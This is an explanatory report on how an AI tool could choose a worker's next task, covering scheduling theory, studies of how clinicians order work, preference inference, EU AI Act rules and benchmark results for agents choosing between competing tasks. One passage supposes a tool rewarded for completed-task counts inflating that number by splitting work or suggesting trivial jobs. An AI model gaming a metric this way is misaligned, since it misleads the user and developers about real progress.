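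If Dana can put a task down halfway, uncertainty also affects which task should come first. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains a method that scores each option separately and always picks the highest. For a task of unknown length, Dana could set various limits on how long to try it. Each limit gives a ratio, which is her chance of finishing within that limit divided by the time she would expect to spend. The task's score here is the highest of these ratios multiplied by the cost of delay.

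Dana has a one in two chance of finishing the customer's question in 15 minutes, so trying it for that long scores 50 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 100, which beats the approval's 80. She should try the question for 15 minutes and, if it turns out to be the long kind, do the approval before going back to it. The expected total is 532.50, compared with 535 for doing the approval first. The gain is tiny, and it disappears if she needs three minutes to pick up the half-read contract again.

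That is a small example of a **switching cost**, which Smith's rule leaves out. The swapping proof assumes that when two neighbouring tasks trade places, the others still happen at the same times. If the time a task takes depends on what Dana did just before it, a swap can lengthen or shorten the rest of the day. Choosing the best order then becomes a form of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. This is a reason to do similar tasks together even when their scores are quite different.

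**New arrivals** change the queue while Dana works through it. Suppose she has only the report at 9:00, and the request for approval arrives at 9:15. If interrupting the report would do no harm, she should start it and break off when the request arrives. If an interruption would ruin her concentration for the morning, she should do nothing until 9:15 and handle the approval first. Counting the approval's delay from when it arrives, the total penalty for delay is 400 if she waits and 490 if she finishes the report first. A tool that looks only at the current list would never recommend waiting.

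Sometimes the tool doesn't need to predict arrivals. Earliest deadline first still minimizes the worst lateness if Dana can interrupt tasks freely and the tool reapplies the rule whenever something arrives. For average waiting time, Scully and Terenin's method stays optimal when tasks arrive at random at a steady average rate. Office requests tend to come in bursts, so that result is only a rough guide.

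A stream of small requests can also delay a large task indefinitely. Suppose next year's plan takes 20 hours and each hour of delay does 10 units of harm, for a score of 0.5. A 15-minute request whose delay does 1 unit of harm an hour scores 4. If such requests fill every day, Dana never starts the plan, even though each choice follows Smith's rule. The mistake is to keep ordering a queue that she can't finish. She has to drop something, and the tool needs to know how important each task is to help her decide what to drop.

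### Tasks worth doing for what they reveal

Some tasks produce only information. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with boxes that cost something to open, and their numbers also work for suppliers. Suppose Dana has an offer worth 10 and will hire only one supplier. She can ask two others for quotes, at a cost of 1 per request. The first has a 50% chance of being worth 14, and the second has a 20% chance of being worth 18. Otherwise, each is worth nothing.

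A tool that subtracts the cost from the average values the suppliers at 6 and 2.6. Both are below her offer of 10, so it recommends that Dana stop looking. That is wrong, because that offer stays open while she asks. Asking the first supplier raises her expected result from 10 to 11, and asking the second instead raises it to 10.6.

She should ask the second supplier first, even though the first seems the obvious place to start. If she asks the other supplier only when the one she starts with disappoints, she can expect 11.4 by starting with the second and 11.3 by starting with the first. The long shot should come first because a success ends the search with a better result, and a failure still leaves the safer supplier to try.

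Scully and Terenin's method finds this order without comparing every possible plan. For each supplier, it calculates how good Dana's existing offer would have to be to make asking for a quote no longer worthwhile. That level is 12 for the first supplier and 13 for the second, so she asks the second supplier first. The method is exact when the suppliers' values are independent, but not if Dana can also hire a supplier without asking for a quote, as is possible in many real choices.

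### A model of the whole to-do list

Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen has given the problem its fullest formal treatment. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) describes a program that gives each task points according to its long-term value, so that the user can just do the task with the most points. The group was mainly concerned with procrastination, which can arise because a task takes effort now but often brings its reward much later.

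The model is a semi-Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices that take varying amounts of time. It has these parts:

- The state records which tasks are done.
- An action is either doing one task to the end or "slacking off", which stands for leisure and lets the model give up on goals that aren't worth the effort.
- Each action takes a random amount of time, based on the user's estimate.
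- Work has a cost for every unit of time. The reward for a goal arrives only when its last task is done, and it shrinks if the user missed deadlines on the way.

The program uses these to calculate the value of each state, which is the most the user can expect to gain from there on. A task's points depend mainly on how much that value rises when the user finishes the task. The program then rescales the points so that they add up to the total value of the user's goals.

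The difficulty is that the number of possible states doubles with each added task, because each task is either done or not. Dana's three tasks have 8 states, but 30 tasks have more than a billion. Stojcheski and colleagues therefore split the problem in two, first choosing among goals and then among the tasks within each goal. If the 30 tasks are divided equally among three goals, the program has to consider only 3,080 states. In their tests, a standard method took 193 seconds for 16 tasks, and the split method handled 800 tasks in about the same time.

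In the model, if the tasks within a goal have no deadlines, any order is equally good because the reward comes only at the end. If they have deadlines, the program puts the task with the earliest deadline first.

The split can cause missed deadlines that were avoidable, which Stojcheski and colleagues show with two equally valuable goals of two tasks each. The first goal has a one-hour task due at hour 1 and a three-hour task due at hour 6. The second has a two-hour task due at hour 3 and a four-hour task due at hour 10. Someone who ignores the goals and always does the task with the earliest deadline will alternate between the goals and finish all four tasks exactly on time. The program finishes one goal before it starts the other, so it misses at least one deadline.

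The model also corrects for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take. It multiplies every estimate by 1.39, a figure the group took from a 1967 study of project planning for lack of a better one. Dana's five and a half hours become about seven hours and 40 minutes. Her order under Smith's rule stays the same, because the factor lowers all three scores by the same proportion, but her latest safe start for the report moves from 13:00 to about 11:25. People probably underestimate some kinds of work more than others, and correcting for that could change the order too.

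The program's recommendations depend on values that the user types in. In the published example, a student rates a master's degree at 5,000, a mathematics course at 1,000 and a seminar at 500. The program fills the student's ten-hour day with four tasks, and the top three have 686, 684 and 683 points, which is too close to strongly favor any one of them. The student had already marked all four tasks for that day, so the example shows the program ordering the student's own choices and gives little evidence of whether it could have made them.

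Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, removed some of these limits a month later. They say the first version assumed that the user could finish everything on time, and gave misleading points when the user couldn't. It also couldn't handle tasks with a fixed order. The new version allows several layers of sub-goals, lets the user mark some as essential, and handled 9 goals containing 576 tasks. It performed as well as an exact calculation on every case the team tried. It still takes its values from the user, so it would rank Dana's approval last if she had forgotten that three people were waiting.

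### What the points did for people

Lieder's group had already tested the idea on people, in four experiments published in 2019. The first was a game in which players flew a plane between six cities and had to accept some losses to reach the most profitable route. Of the 186 players in the analysis, those who saw the true profits lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw profits adjusted to include each flight's long-term value gained a median of 5. A simpler scheme, which added a bonus for every flight towards the most profitable city, did not reliably improve scores, partly because it rewarded a bad shortcut.

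The second experiment tested ways of showing this information to 316 players of the same game. Stars helped when they combined a flight's immediate profit with its long-term value. Players who saw the two separately and had to add them up did no better than players without stars. If that carries over to offices, a tool should give Dana one ranking instead of several scores to weigh.

In the third experiment, 111 people recruited online got a to-do list of five writing assignments. They had ten days, and anyone who finished all five earned $20. Some saw no points, some saw the same number of points for every task, and the rest saw points or virtual dollars calculated by the model. Equal points made no difference, but 85% of the people who saw the model's incentives finished all five assignments, compared with 56% of the others.

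Scientific American quoted Mike Oaksford, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, as calling this gap "quite impressive" and convincing evidence about procrastination. It is weaker evidence about choosing tasks, because participants had to complete all five assignments to earn the bonus, so none of them was the wrong one to pick. Most of the benefit came from getting people started. With the model's incentives, 87% completed a first assignment, compared with 60% without them. Nearly everyone who completed one finished the rest.

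The fourth experiment comes closest to Dana's problem. Participants had ten assignments in two projects that took about equally long, but one paid $20 and the other $1. Without points, 33% did some work on the $1 project. When points depended only on a task's length, 42% did. With the model's points, which were negative for the $1 project, 11% did. More people also finished the $20 project with the model's points than without points (42% compared with 35%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

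So the points steered people away from poor projects, at least for a week and with small sums at stake. But the researchers had set the value of each project and told the participants what it was. The experiment shows that people choose better when they are shown a correct value. A next-action tool first has to work out that value from Dana's messages, and none of the four experiments tested whether a tool can do this.

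### If the agent can do everything at once

One objection is that this scheduling theory describes a worker who does one thing at a time. An AI agent can run many copies of itself. If it can write the report, answer the customer and check the design at once, it may seem not to need to choose.

If a task is cheap to run and needs nobody's attention, the tool should start it straight away, and the order hardly matters. But much of Dana's work still needs her attention. Suppose the agent works overnight and has drafts of the report and the customer's answer ready at 9:00. She needs an hour and a half to check the report and 15 minutes to check the answer. The approval still takes her half an hour, because her colleagues want her judgement of the design.

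Under Smith's rule, the customer's answer now scores 200, the approval 80 and the report 53. The best order costs 222.50 and the worst 312.50. Parallel work has cut the cost by more than half, but Dana still has to choose an order, and she should now start with the customer's answer instead of the approval. A tool that kept the order it had worked out for Dana working unaided would wrongly put the approval first.

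Lenstra and Shmoys describe a factory version of the same situation, in which every job goes through three stages. The middle stage handles one job at a time, while the first and last can handle any number at once. Even so, finding the order that completes the last job soonest is NP-hard. A simple rule is to take the waiting job with the longest final stage whenever the middle stage is free. This always finishes in less than twice the best possible time. If the middle stage is Dana's attention, she should deal early with whatever sets off the most work for others, which may well be the design approval.

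Agents can also add to the demands on Dana's attention. If twenty worked at once and stopped to ask as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did in the simulated company, she would have about eight interruptions to prioritize before doing any of her own work.

Money also remains limited. Usage limits already keep Claude Duet from checking accounts continually, so even reading the queue uses budget that could be spent on something else. Some actions also rule each other out. The agent can draft three sets of contract terms at once, but Dana can offer the customer only one.

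Other people's time is scarce too. If the agent sends the company's lawyer five contract questions in one minute, the questions are now waiting on the lawyer instead of Dana. The lawyer can answer only one at a time and may well start with a less urgent one unless the agent says which is due at noon.

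## Whose priorities should it follow, and how could it learn them?

The best order for Dana's three tasks depended on how much harm an hour's delay would do to each. Stojcheski and colleagues had users type in those figures, but few people would do that for every email. A next-action tool therefore has to work out most of them from Dana's stated priorities (what she says), revealed priorities (what she does) and endorsed priorities (what she would approve of after thinking it over), which often conflict.

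Suppose Dana told the tool in January that her reports come first, but on 17 of the last 20 mornings she dealt with small requests first. Looking back on Friday, she says she should have started with the report on most of those 17 mornings, but was right to clear the requests on four of them because colleagues were stuck. A tool that follows her statement would start with the report every day, while one that follows her behaviour would start with small requests as often as she did. Only her reflection shows that which task should come first depends on whether anyone is stuck.

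Stated priorities are easy to collect, but people state only a few, in general terms, and seldom update them. "Reports come first" doesn't specify how long Dana may keep three colleagues waiting while she works on a report. Dana may also say what her manager would like to hear, especially if her manager can read the tool's settings.

Revealed priorities are plentiful and cover situations Dana never thought to mention, but they are hard to interpret because an action can have many causes. She may open a message because it is at the top, answer it because it is easy, and leave the report because she is tired.

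Endorsed priorities are probably closest to what users want from such a tool, but also the hardest to get. Reviewing yesterday's choices takes time away from today's tasks. Dana also knows how those choices turned out, so she may condemn a sensible one that went badly. And she can't reflect on a task that neither she nor the tool remembered.

Watching Dana for longer doesn't settle which reading of her behaviour is right. If she spends seventeen mornings on small requests, she may value them, but the evidence fits equally well if she values the report and keeps putting it off. It even fits if she wants to avoid small requests and is very bad at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some of the absurd explanations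 are about as simple as the sensible ones. To tell them apart, the tool needs something besides behaviour, such as Dana's own word or an assumption about how people tend to go wrong.

### How people choose when nobody chooses for them

Researchers know a fair amount about how people misjudge priorities. One habit is to favour whatever has a deadline. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, point out that people can have good reasons for doing an urgent task before an important one. The important task may be harder, the urgent one may have a more certain payoff, or the person may plan to do both. The paper's five experiments tried to remove these reasons and test whether people still favoured the urgent task.

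In one of them, students chose between two equally long writing tasks, one paying three chocolates and the other five. When neither task was more urgent, 13% chose the one that paid less. When that task had a short time limit, 31% chose it, although the limit left them plenty of time and didn't raise the pay. Most students still picked the better-paid task, and those who didn't gave up only two chocolates, so the effect could be smaller when a contract is at stake. Zhu, quoted by the training association ATD (2018), thinks people focus so much on the timeframe that they "lose sight of the outcomes". If she is right, a tool could help Dana by showing each task's value alongside its deadline.

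Emergency doctors at a large hospital on the US East Coast were more likely to pick less seriously ill patients when they were busier. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) studied two years of the hospital's records, covering more than 90,000 patient visits. Doctors picked their next patient from a shared electronic queue, and the researchers used the records to reconstruct who was waiting at each pick. For each extra patient a doctor was already treating, the odds of picking a less seriously ill patient next rose by 18%. A doctor with a 20% chance of picking such a patient would have about a 23% chance with one more patient to look after.

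The habit looked productive in the short run, because easy patients leave sooner. But the doctors who favoured easy cases most when busy took 5.6% longer per patient than the others, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. They also did about 6% less billable work per patient. This comparison can't show what caused what, since slow doctors may pick easy cases because they are slow.

The 2020 version of *Task Selection and Workload* uses six years of records and finds a similar pattern. Doctors who preferred easy cases seemed to get through more patients per shift, but they got through less once the analysis accounted for the complexity of the cases. Doing easy cases was also associated with less improvement in speed over time. Workload had a smaller effect in this version, with each additional patient raising the chance of an easy pick by 8%, according to Fast Company.

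The paper's laboratory experiments deserve less weight than its hospital data. Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, ran the experiments, and Harvard later found that she had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Her co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that traces the data behind her papers, that they never had the raw laboratory data. She did not help collect or analyse the hospital data.

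The largest of these studies, *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018), analysed 2.4 million scan readings by radiologists at a firm that assigned scans to doctors' queues at random and expected the doctors to read them in order of arrival. The doctors departed from that order more than 42% of the time, according to Entrepreneur's *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*. They tended to group similar scans together or to take the one they expected to finish fastest.

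Doctors took 13% longer to read scans when they chose their own order instead of following their queue. Pearson reports in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* that their firm would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profit by 3% if they had kept to the queue. The firm assigned scans at random, so the doctors who departed from the queue most probably didn't just have harder scans.

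Picking the quickest scan reduced productivity the most, and the slowdown lasted beyond that scan. In the study's online appendix, the next scan took about 3% longer to read than expected for its type and the state of the queue.

A tool that learns to predict Dana's next task will learn habits like these along with her priorities. Trained on the emergency doctors' records, it would learn to recommend easier patients when doctors were busiest. It would also score well on any test that counts how often its pick matches the doctor's, because picks that copy the habit would count as correct. Similarly, it would steer Dana toward easier tasks on her busiest days, when doing tasks in a bad order harms her most.

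### Reasons the tool can't see

People who depart from a prescribed order often know something the order leaves out. Dana may put off the design approval because the designer told her in the corridor that a new version is coming. A tool with only the written request would treat the delay as procrastination, and if it pushed her to approve the design at once, she would have to review it twice.

The radiology study gives this reply some support. As doctors gained experience, they departed from the order more often and each departure slowed them less, so they may have been learning when it was worthwhile. Departures still slowed them down on average. But the study's main measure was reading time, which can't show whether a departure was good for the patient. If a surgeon phoned to ask for a scan urgently, the doctor was right to move it forward, even if that slowed her down.

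Choosing the order may also account for some of the lost time. Doctors read similar scans faster when the scans happened to arrive together, but lost time when they grouped the scans themselves. *Discretionary Task Ordering* takes this as a sign that the effort of departing from the queue's order outweighed the benefit of repetition. Software can search a queue without using the doctor's time, so a tool that grouped similar tasks for Dana might let her benefit from repetition without spending time on the grouping. That is a reason to study the orders people choose, even though those orders slowed these doctors down.

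Another hospital study, *Who Should See the Patient?* (Atkinson and Saghafian, 2019), examined when professional judgement improves on a routine, using data from more than 4,700 stays at a children's hospital. The researchers surveyed physicians on whether a generalist or a specialist should normally treat each of 73 diagnoses, then compared stays that followed this routine with stays that departed from it. For well-defined conditions, departures were associated with shorter stays and lower costs. For conditions that need a lot of contact with the patient, they were associated with lower costs and changes in adverse events that the researchers counted as a benefit, but also with less efficient care. For highly complex or resource-intensive cases, departures were harmful or had no clear benefit.

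This concerns who does a task, not when to do it, so it applies only loosely to Dana's queue. It does suggest that a tool shouldn't have one policy for all departures. It also goes against the common view that experts most need freedom in the hardest cases.

A tool can learn more from a departure if the worker gives the reason. Entrepreneur reports that the radiology researchers suggested workers note when they leave the assigned order and why they think it helps, so that their employer can test the idea. Dana could give her reason with a single tap on "waiting for a new version" when she skips the approval. The tool would then raise the approval again when the new version arrives, instead of treating approvals as unimportant to her.

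### Opens, replies and completions

Most software learns from whatever it can count, rather than asking for reasons. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, 2010) describes how Google ranked email this way. Google's model estimated the chance that a user would act on a message, for example by opening or replying to it, within a certain time of its arrival. It used evidence such as how often the user had read that sender's earlier mail. One part of the model was the same for everybody and another adapted to each user, who could also correct it by marking messages as important or unimportant. Google employees with Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading email than those without it.

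That works well enough for sorting an inbox, where a mistake only moves a message lower on the screen. But the model treats a quick response as a sign of importance. If Dana answers a lunch invitation within a minute but thinks about a contract for a week before opening the file again, the model will rank the invitation above the email about the contract. A next-action tool that learned from such data would mistake urgency for importance.

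Opens and replies are easy-to-measure proxies for what the user wants. Counting opens favours messages with intriguing subject lines, which outsiders can learn to write. Counting replies favours conversation, so a thread in which Dana writes twelve short answers outranks an approval that takes her one click and lets three people get back to work.

Counting completed tasks favours small ones, though it seems a better measure because finishing work is the point. Suppose Dana has a customer's question that takes an hour to answer and six minor requests that take ten minutes each. Each hour of delay does 50 units of harm for the question and 2 for each request. By 10:00 she will have completed six tasks if she starts with the minor requests, but only one if she starts with the customer's question. Yet delay does 107 units of harm in total if she does the minor requests first, compared with 69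 if she follows Smith's rule and answers the customer first.

*The psychology of task management* (Rusou, Amar and Ayal, 2020) describes a "smaller tasks trap", people's supposed tendency to keep choosing small tasks even when this is less efficient. A tool whose developers reward it for the number of tasks completed would have the same tendency by design. It could also raise that number without helping Dana, by splitting the report into ten steps or suggesting trivial jobs that she is sure to tick off.

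Radiology also shows how a proxy can change the order of real work. Remote radiologists who choose scans from a shared pool usually earn a set amount per scan, however long it takes. Quiroga and colleagues analysed more than 2.1 million scans that 115 such radiologists read for 62 hospitals between 2014 and 2017, according to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*. Low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved were finished sooner, mainly because radiologists picked them up sooner. When there were more of these scans, higher-priority ones took longer and were more likely to be late.

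The radiologists didn't neglect medically urgent scans. Medium-priority work suffered most, such as a scan that has little medical urgency but that a patient needs before going home. Much of Dana's work is probably like that. People notice when urgent work is late, but a design approval with no due date can slip for days before anyone complains.

A tool can also create the evidence it learns from. If it puts small tasks at the top of Dana's list, she will do more of them, partly because they are at the top. The tool then records a preference for small tasks and ranks them higher the next week. A developer who looked at the data would see that Dana nearly always follows the suggestions, and might conclude that the tool predicts her priorities well.

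A better proxy for Dana's queue might be how many hours of waiting she saves other people. Clearing the approval at 9:30 instead of 14:30 saves three colleagues five hours each, or 15 hours in total. This reflects the harm caused by delay better than a count of completed tasks does, and messages often show who is waiting. But it leaves out work that nobody is waiting for yet, such as next year's product plan.

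### Models built from everything on the screen

Newer systems try to work out what a user is doing and why, which clicks alone don't show. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that observes a person's activity, mainly through screenshots, and writes guesses about the person in plain sentences, each with a confidence level. For example, it might infer from messages with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. As new activity comes in, the system finds related guesses and strengthens, revises or drops them. Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant that uses these guesses to suggest and start work without being asked.

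In the team's tests, the guesses were mostly accurate, and the confidence levels were a reasonable guide to which ones to trust. The format also lets users of a next-action tool check its guesses about their priorities. If the tool writes "Dana considers the weekly report less important than customer questions", Dana can endorse, reject or correct that revealed priority. This would be much harder if the priority were represented only by numbers inside a model.

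Watching a worker more closely still leaves her behaviour ambiguous. Suppose Dana opens the report, types two lines and switches to her email. She may be avoiding the report, or she may have decided it can wait. The screenshots fit both explanations, which call for opposite suggestions. The screenshots also contain messages from colleagues who never agreed to have software read them.

Shaikh and colleagues went on to predict behaviour directly in a 2026 paper, *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They collected a month of phone use from 20 people, more than 360,000 actions in all, and trained a model to predict each person's next action. They used another language model to rate how well the predictions matched what happened. About 17% matched reasonably well, rising to 26% among the predictions the model was most confident in. Because there are thousands of possible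 answers at any moment, these results are impressive.

Such a predictor would be useful for preparing a task before the worker starts it. If it predicts that Dana will answer the customer next, the tool can open the contract at the right clause. The predictor would be much less useful for telling her what to do, because even a perfect one would only recommend what she was about to do anyway, including choices she would later regret.

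It may be best to use each kind of evidence for what it shows most reliably. Dana's behaviour is a good source of facts, such as how long her reports take or whose messages usually lead to work. Her statements can supply rough values and firm rules, and her reflection can correct both. On Fridays, the tool could show her two moments from the week when the choice between tasks was close, and ask which task she would now put first. This would take perhaps a minute a week and give about a hundred comparisons a year. The tool should pick cases where her answer would change future rankings.

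### When the worker, the employer and colleagues disagree

Even if the tool had exact information about what Dana wants, following her wishes might not be right. Postponing the design approval doesn't harm Dana, but it harms three colleagues. If the tool counted only the tasks for which somebody will hold her responsible, it would put the approval last. Her colleagues would then bear 200 more units of harm than in the best order, while the customer and the readers of the report would together bear 65 fewer. The order is the same as when the tool had no information that anybody was waiting, but here it has that information and doesn't count the harm to them.

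The employer has a strong claim to set the tool's priorities, since it pays for Dana's time and can see plans that she can't. It will also often choose and configure the tool. Dana has a claim too, because she answers for the work and knows the most about it. If she believes the tool serves her manager, she may stop telling it the truth, including her reasons for skipping a task, which it could otherwise use. Her colleagues suffer much of the harm when she does tasks in a bad order, and they have no access to the settings.

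An employer's priorities may also be unclear to its own staff. Researchers at the University of British Columbia studied more than 186,000 emergency admissions at the four largest emergency departments in Metro Vancouver, according to Medical Xpress' *Emergency room patients acuity levels not always considered when within wait time* (2019). Doctors had a measure of how ill each patient was and targets for how long patients should wait. They sometimes put the targets ahead of severity, and gave severity more weight once the target time had passed. The researchers largely blamed unclear guidelines.

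Software with two goals and no rule for choosing between them would have the same problem. Doctors can read a vague guideline in different ways, so some of them will get it right. But a company-wide tool may apply one reading to everybody, and if that reading is wrong, nobody will have a queue based on a different reading to compare it with.

The problem gets harder if Dana's colleagues have tools of their own. Suppose each of the three people waiting for the approval has an assistant that sends her a reminder every hour. By noon, her tool has received about nine reminders for one half-hour task. If it treats reminders as evidence of urgency, it favors the colleagues whose assistants send the most. But if it ignores them, it may miss the one with the news that the design now has to go to the printer at 13:00.

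A tool that serves both Dana and her employer also has to keep some things from each of them. Say she has a medical appointment at 15:00 that is only in her private calendar. The tool should have her start the report earlier, but it shouldn't give the reason in a log that her manager can read.

It might work for the employer to set a few fixed requirements, such as legal deadlines and promises to customers, and for Dana to order everything else. The tool could then show whose rule put a task at the top. If it displayed "First because of the company's rule on customer contracts," Dana could dispute that reason or at least take it to the right person. This division doesn't settle what she owes her three colleagues, unless the company makes a rule about blocked work or she chooses to give their time the same weight as her own.

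### Work that people enjoy

The figures for Dana's tasks don't include whether she likes doing them. This matters partly because a tool that does some tasks itself also determines which ones are left for her. If it writes the reports and leaves her to check them, she may get more done but find her day much duller.

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how far people will sacrifice results for a worker's enjoyment. They asked 800 people in the US to play a manager who assigns each project to either a human worker or an AI system. Participants saw how many points more or less accurate the human would be than the AI, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. For 200 participants, the projects had no stated stakes, while the other 600 saw projects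 labelled low, medium or high stakes.

Participants gave up accuracy for enjoyment. When the stakes were unspecified, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, participants tended to prefer the human only when the human would enjoy the project at least 35 points more than their usual work. Sparing someone unpleasant work counted for more than giving them pleasant work. Offsetting a point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment when the human would dislike the project and 4.1 when they would like it.

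Accuracy also counted for more when the stakes were higher. A point of accuracy was worth 3.0 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.0 at medium stakes and 6.1 at high stakes. With the same 10-point gap in accuracy, the human would have to enjoy a high-stakes project about 61 points more than usual, compared with 30 for a low-stakes one.

The researchers gave the same decisions to 21 language models, most of which reacted more strongly to the stakes than people did. At low stakes, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less weight, and for five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy. The models also differed a lot from one another, so a company that switched its tool to a different model could unintentionally change who gets the pleasant work.

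The label "high stakes" therefore affects a model's decision more than a person's. A manager who labels every project that way will still give some weight to what her staff enjoy, at least if she is like the participants, whereas some of the models would give it no weight.

The study leaves out much of what makes the problem hard in an office. Participants assigned imaginary projects to strangers and didn't have to put one worker's tasks in order. They also knew exactly how accurate each worker would be and how much the human would enjoy the work. A next-action tool would have to guess both. It could ask Dana what she enjoys or infer it from what she does first, but inferring it brings back the ambiguity in her behaviour.

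Suppose Dana starts most mornings with design reviews. She may be putting off the report, or she may like design reviews and work better for the rest of the day after doing one. In the second case, a tool that treated the habit as a mistake and corrected it would make her mornings worse, and perhaps her afternoons too. She might well endorse the habit if asked.

### When the EU's AI Act would apply

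The European Union's AI Act may classify some of these tools as high-risk, which would bring extra duties for the companies involved. The employment entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". It also covers systems that make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

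Whether the entry covers a next-action tool depends on what the provider intends the tool for and how it chooses tasks. If Dana's employer uses a tool that divides incoming requests among her team by how quickly each person has handled similar ones, the entry seems to fit exactly. The entry probably doesn't cover a tool that orders her own tasks only by deadline and duration, because the ranking doesn't depend on her behaviour or traits.

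The hard case is a tool that learns from Dana's habits and then orders tasks that are already hers. One could argue that it allocates nothing, since she has to do all three tasks in any order. That argument is more convincing if she picked the tool herself and can ignore it. If her employer installed it and expects her to follow it, the tool is deciding what she works on each hour, which is close to allocating tasks. A tool that also reports to her manager how often she follows its advice could come under the part about monitoring performance.

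The Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision that a person makes. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour or performance at work. A tool that keeps a detailed model of how Dana works would have trouble showing that it doesn't profile people.

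Providers of tools that count as high-risk must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the tools so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a tool at work. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, moves it to 2 December 2027 for this part of the list.

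## How well do current models choose between competing tasks?

Most tests of workplace agents don't require the agent to choose between competing tasks. AutoBuddy-Bench scores how well agents find and execute tasks, not how well they rank them. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gives agents a workload of up to 30 tasks, but the tasks have no deadline, value or priority, and a dispatcher releases them in order of arrival. A model could do well on both tests and still choose the wrong next task for a worker.

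*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST in South Korea and the University of Minnesota, presents the most direct test of how models choose between tasks, a simulation called Proactivity-Gym. It has ten hand-written scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days of a user's work or private life. Messages and events arrive on a simulated clock, the agent's earlier actions affect what happens later, and a language model plays the user. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without approval.

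### Two tasks and one free slot

Once in each scenario, two tasks compete for a resource such as time or attention. One will miss its deadline if the agent leaves it until the next opportunity, but the other can wait. In the shopping scenario, the user, Jordan, has a 20-minute phone session on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the purchase of a monitor takes 10 minutes and discussing its warranty takes 20, so they don't both fit. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days. The agent should bring up the purchase on Tuesday and move the warranty to Jordan's free session on Sunday.

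To pass, the agent must give the urgent task immediate attention and explicitly put off the other one. It doesn't have to finish the urgent task; asking for approval to start it is enough. It fails if it tries to do both at once or doesn't mention the second task. Nobody tells the agent that it faces a choice, and in some scenarios it has to find the second task in old messages or the calendar.

Suppose that at 11:00 Dana has finished neither the customer's answer nor the design approval. A tool that starts on the answer would pass if it tells her that the approval will wait until noon, and fail if it never mentions the approval.

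Oh and colleagues tested nine models in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 23 combinations. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. They ran each combination through every scenario three times with each version of the user, for 90 runs per combination. Two other language models judged the choices, and the published scores are averages of their verdicts.

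Claude Opus 5 passed 51.7% of the time on average, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 17.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 16.7%. The table shows the four commercial models in each of their harnesses. None of the five models with downloadable weights passed more than 7.2% of the time in any harness.

| Model | Harness | Chose the urgent task | Explicitly deferred the other | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 84.4% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
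| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.3% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw | 74.4% | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenClaw | 61.1% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 53.3% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenClaw | 61.7% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 45.0% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The average over all combinations was about 20% at most in every scenario, so one or two unusually hard scenarios don't explain the low scores. But the 90 runs contain only ten different choices, so small differences between models mean little.

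### Wrong task, or no word about the other one?

Across all 23 combinations, the agents chose the urgent task in 44.3% of runs, explicitly deferred the other in 10.8%, and did both in 10.2%. In about 38% of the failed runs, the agent chose the urgent task and failed only because it didn't explicitly defer the other one. In the remaining 62%, the agent didn't choose the urgent task, but the published results don't show whether it chose the wrong one, only read a few records, or did nothing.

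The stronger models did better at the first half of the test, choosing the urgent task, than on the test as a whole. Claude Opus 5 chose the urgent task in 79% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 63%, a much smaller gap than in their overall scores. In more than half of its failed runs, each model had still chosen the urgent task.

These shares depend heavily on which model judges the runs. Qwen 3.8-27B judged that the agent had chosen the urgent task in 31% of runs, and Gemini 3.8-Flash in 57%. By Qwen's verdicts, about a fifth of the failures came only from not deferring the other task, compared with more than half by Gemini's. The two judges gave the same overall verdict 90% of the time, but mostly because both marked nearly every run as a failure. They agreed on only about a third of the runs that at least one of them passed. But they ranked the combinations in nearly the same order, so Claude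 Opus 5's lead is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

Failing an agent for not mentioning the second task is strict, because the agent could handle the urgent task now and still bring up the other one in time. But a user who hears nothing can't tell whether the tool has postponed a task or missed it. The judges also rated, on a scale of 0 to 100, whether the agent had a workable plan for the task that could wait. Claude Opus 5 averaged 51 and no other model averaged above 16, so agents that didn't mention the second task usually had no plan for it.

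### The harness and the missing reasoning

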